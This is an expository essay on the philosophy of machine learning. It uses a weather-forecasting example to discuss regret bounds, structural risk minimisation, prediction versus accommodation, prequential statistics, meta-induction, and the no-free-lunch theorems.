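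For yes/no questions, the online-to-batch conversion cannot weaken the condition for low excess risk, because no learner succeeds on a class of infinite VC dimension. The direct online route needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. In convex problems such as the one with missing readings, however, low excess risk does not require uniform convergence.

The second guarantee is useful because it lets us find out whether we chose a good class. We can learn much the same thing from progressive validation, which doesn't need uniform convergence. If the class is far too rich, the learner may forecast badly, but we will then see that its average loss is high. So we don't need to keep the class simple just to find out how well we are predicting.

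### Trading fit for simplicity

It is hard to choose a simple class when we know little about the subject. In a 2026 paper on regularisation, Sterkenburg therefore defends a more flexible rule, which allows a complex class but trades fit for simplicity when choosing from it. Suppose the weather service separates rainy mornings from dry ones with a curve on a chart of pressure and humidity. The curves up to any fixed degree have finite VC dimension, but the class of all such curves does not. Structural risk minimisation (SRM), a method due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, chooses the curve with the lowest value of

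training error + c·√((d_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here k is the degree of the curve, d_k is the VC dimension of the curves up to that degree, and c is a constant. The service fixes the weights w_k in advance, and they add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every k at once, the risk of the chosen curve exceeds that of the best curve of degree k by at most twice the penalty for k.

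Sterkenburg argues that favouring simple curves is reasonable even if the truth may be complicated, because SRM gains a lot if the best rule is in a simple class and loses little if it is not. For example, suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05. If the best rule is in the class of dimension 25, the bound for SRM is a little over half the bound for ERM on the largest class. If the best rule is only in the largest class, the bound for SRM is about 2% larger than the bound for ERM.

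The argument's first premise is that we must trade fit for simplicity to get these guarantees. Sterkenburg proves that plain ERM cannot provide them when the whole class has infinite VC dimension, but acknowledges having no proof that every other method fails.

Validation appears to be a counterexample, because its guarantee is comparable to the one for SRM but it contains no penalty for complexity. The service runs ERM for each of m degrees on the first half of its data, then selects the curve with the fewest errors on the second half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, prove that this selection adds at most √(ln m/n) to the expected risk of the best of the m methods. For 100 degrees and 10,000 days, that is about 0.021. If the service considers the first n degrees when it has n examples, it eventually includes every degree, and the selection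 step still adds only a term of order √(ln n/n).

Curves that are too flexible still tend to lose, because they fit noise in the first half of the data that does not recur in the second. Sterkenburg mentions cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, as a possible exception. He suggests that if cross-validation has similar guarantees, we may only have to proceed "as if" we were trading fit for simplicity. This weaker conclusion seems right. It also fits Hedge with unequal starting weights, whose regret against rule i is at most ln(1/wᵢ)/η + ηn/8. Rules with low starting weights get weaker guarantees, as in SRM, but they need not be more complex.

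### Prediction and accommodation

A theory predicts a fact if its author constructed the theory without using the fact, and accommodates the fact if its author built the theory to fit it. Predictivists hold that a theory gets more support from facts it predicted than from those it accommodated. Their opponents reply that support should depend only on the theory and the facts, not on the history of who knew what.

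Balduzzi (2014), in *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable*, describes regret as the difference between how well a strategy predicts events and how well the theory explains them afterwards.

Balduzzi also connects the gap to Karl Popper's idea that a good theory must be falsifiable. One of Balduzzi's measures of falsifiability is twice the average error of a theory's best rule when the answers are random. A theory that can fit every pattern scores 0, and one whose best rule gets half of the random answers wrong scores 1. The best strategy's gap per round is at most 1 minus this score.

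Committing to a rule in advance gives a tighter bound on its risk. Suppose Ann writes down rule 417 before the first day, and Bob chooses the same rule after 10,000 days because it did best out of 1,000 rules. The rule was wrong on 20% of the days. Ann can use the inequality for a single rule and be 95% confident that the rule's risk is below 21.2%. Bob has to use the union bound, which gives 22.2%.

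The rule and the data are the same, so the risk is the same too. The bounds differ because the proof of Ann's bound requires the choice of rule to be independent of the examples that test it, whichever came first. If 1,000 forecasters had each written down a different rule in advance and we heard only from the most successful, we would have to use Bob's bound for Ann's rule. Bob could test a rule on old records and use Ann's bound, as long as he had not used those records to choose the rule.

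This is close to the position that Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober defended in 2004. They argued that successful prediction matters because it is evidence that the theorist did not overfit. Prediction can lose its advantage over accommodation if we know that the theorist who accommodated the data balanced fit against complexity properly. The bounds for finite classes are consistent with this, since ERM with the right penalty does about as well as the online route.

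Prediction has a greater advantage when we cannot calculate a useful penalty. A scientist may have tried many ideas without recording them, so nobody knows how large the class was. In the problem with missing readings, no penalty based on uniform convergence is small enough to be useful. Training error can also overstate the risk, as when one-pass SGD fits its sample badly but does well on new data. In all three cases, losses on examples predicted in advance still estimate the average risk correctly.

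ERM also requires some advance commitment. Suppose the service sees its data, draws a complicated curve through every point, and then declares a class that contains only this curve. Such a class seems to have no complexity to penalise. Malcolm Forster and Sober raised a version of this problem in 1994. Sterkenburg answers that ERM's guarantee holds only for a class chosen before seeing the sample. The online learner must fix each forecast in advance as well as its class.

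Both guarantees strictly apply to procedures, not to the particular rules they produce, and Sterkenburg notes that even a separate test set does not remove this difficulty. We can reason, as Ronald Fisher did, that either the bound holds or something exceptional has happened, or we can follow Jerzy Neyman and adopt the procedure because it will rarely lead us into error in the long run. The conversion therefore supports testing forecasts before learning from the answers, but it does not show that predicting a fact makes it better evidence for a hypothesis.

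### Judging forecasters by their forecasts

The statistician Philip Dawid built a theory of statistics around such tests in 1984. He called it prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Its main principle is that we should judge a forecaster only by the forecasts it made and the outcomes that followed. The learner's average loss satisfies this principle, but the union bound for ERM violates it because the bound also depends on rules that the service might have chosen but did not.

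Here is how forecasts can penalise complexity without a separate term. One forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. Another estimates the chance by Laplace's rule, (rainy days so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). The table gives their total log loss over ten days and that of the best constant forecast in hindsight:

| Rainy days out of ten | Always 50% | Laplace's rule | Best constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
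| 5 | 6.93 | 7.93 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 6.93 | 6.20 | 5.00 |

With five rainy days, the flexible forecaster does worse because it had to learn a probability that the fixed forecaster assumed from the start. With eight, it does better despite having to learn. If we judged the flexible forecaster by its best constant in hindsight, it could never do worse than the fixed one. Its regret, about 1.0 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, is the extra loss from having to learn that constant.

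The same calculation appears in Bayesian statistics. The probability a model assigns to a whole sequence is the product of its forecasts for each day given the earlier days, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the model's total log loss. Comparing Bayesian models by this probability therefore amounts to comparing their forecasts. Sterkenburg and Grünwald credit Dawid with first pointing out the close connections between Bayesian methods and cross-validation.

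### Regret as a defence of induction

Hans Reichenbach accepted that we cannot prove induction reliable, and tried instead to show that it is the best we can do. He argued that induction works if nature is uniform, and that no other method works either if it is not. But a clairvoyant could still predict correctly in an irregular world.

*Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (Schurz, 2024) describes a way around this objection. Its "meta-inductivist" applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. The meta-inductivist tracks the records of all accessible methods, including any clairvoyants, and averages their forecasts with exponential weights. This is Hedge with averaged forecasts and a shrinking learning rate. With m methods and a convex loss between 0 and 1, its average loss after n rounds exceeds the best method's by at most 1.77·√(ln m/n) on every sequence.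 For 1,000 methods and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.047. Following the method with the best record so far is not enough, for the same reason that follow the leader fails.

The second step of the argument is empirical. Scientific induction has so far predicted better than clairvoyance or guessing, so a meta-inductivist now favours it. Schurz argues that this step is not circular, because a theorem has already justified meta-induction. He claims only that meta-induction is optimal among the accessible methods, so it may predict badly if they all do.

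Most of the objections concern what follows from this optimality. Sterkenburg argues that it can justify relying on induction now, for the next prediction, but not as a general policy. Schurz replies that scientific theories are also justified only relative to the present evidence. For predictions of distant events, he uses exchangeability, the condition that the probability of a sequence does not depend on the order of its events. Every i.i.d. sequence satisfies it. He argues that predictive success can justify such a condition after the fact, but concedes that laws claimed to hold forever need further principles.

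Sterkenburg (2019), in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, argues that the theorem must also hold for a growing pool of methods, since people keep inventing new ones. Schurz has extended his results to growing pools. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, challenges the step from meta-induction to ordinary induction.

Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, raises two problems for the same step. The first is how to tell which methods count as inductive. Schurz and Paul Thorn suggested using John Norton's theory, which holds that background facts about a subject determine which inductions are good. Bakshi replies that this theory and meta-induction can conflict. For example, Marie Curie inferred the crystal form of radium chloride from that of barium chloride. Under Norton's theory, the inference is good because of known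 facts about crystals, but at the time there was no record of success to support it.

Bakshi's second problem is that many methods have the same record as induction so far but will disagree with it later. They resemble Nelson Goodman's predicates, which fit all past observations but imply a change at some future date. Suppose the pool contains ordinary induction and 1,000 rivals that have copied it until now, each of which will start predicting the opposite on a different day among the next 1,000. All 1,001 methods have the same weight today. Only one rival predicts the opposite for tomorrow, so the meta-inductivist agrees almost completely with induction. About half the methods predict the opposite for 500 days from now.

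If induction keeps working, the meta-inductivist will reduce each rival's weight once it starts to fail, and keep its own regret low. But we cannot use a record that all the methods share to decide today which of them to trust for distant events. This example therefore supports Sterkenburg's distinction between the next prediction and a general policy. Tomorrow's forecast also depends on the pool, and would be different if the pool contained many rivals that change tomorrow.

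### What each guarantee assumes

A regret bound needs no assumption about nature, but it only compares past losses. The risk bound adds the i.i.d. assumption, which Sterkenburg calls a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption. The bounds for dependent data relax this assumption, but a guarantee for the future still needs some stable connection between past and future examples.

Even with this assumption, a learner cannot do well in every situation. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, are often taken to show that all learning algorithms are equally good. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an example in which we predict on three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 deterministic prediction methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three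 mistakes in one, so its average error is 1/2.

This average treats all histories as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that past breakfasts carry no information about future ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept that assumption. They defend the weaker claim that every method using only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

Regret bounds are compatible with both statements. Suppose an algorithm, "anti-Hedge", raises a rule's weight after each loss. On the alternating sequence where follow the leader did badly, with η = ln 2, anti-Hedge loses about 0.41 a day and Hedge about 0.59. But if one of two rules is always right and the other always wrong, anti-Hedge always gives the wrong rule at least half of the weight, so its regret is at least n/2 at any learning rate. Neither algorithm is better on all sequences, but only Hedge has a useful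 guarantee, because with a suitable learning rate its regret is at most √(n ln 2/2) on every sequence.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend ERM in a similar way against "anti-ERM", which picks the rule with the highest training error. As the sample grows, ERM approaches the best rule in a suitable class, while anti-ERM approaches the worst. This comparison assumes i.i.d. data, but the comparison between Hedge's and anti-Hedge's regret guarantees does not.

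They call such a justification model-relative. ERM and Hedge each take data and a class of rules as inputs, and their guarantees compare them only with rules in that class. Someone who defends reading induction as ERM can therefore reply that the online learner also minimises something computed from the data, relative to a class chosen beforehand.

The part about the class is correct, so the online route still needs an inductive bias. The part about minimising is true of Hedge, but no ordinary penalty makes it true of one-pass SGD on every convex problem.

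The choice of class and the i.i.d. assumption still need justification. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's problem. But they draw on Sober's argument that Hume confused the claim that every induction needs some assumption with the claim that every induction needs the same assumption. The second does not follow from the first. The weather service has to assume that future days will resemble the recorded ones in the relevant way and that at least one of its 1,000 rules is good, but not that nature is uniform in general. If the first assumption holds, the service can tell from the losses on its own forecasts whether it has found a good predictor. But no record of past days can establish that assumption without a further induction.
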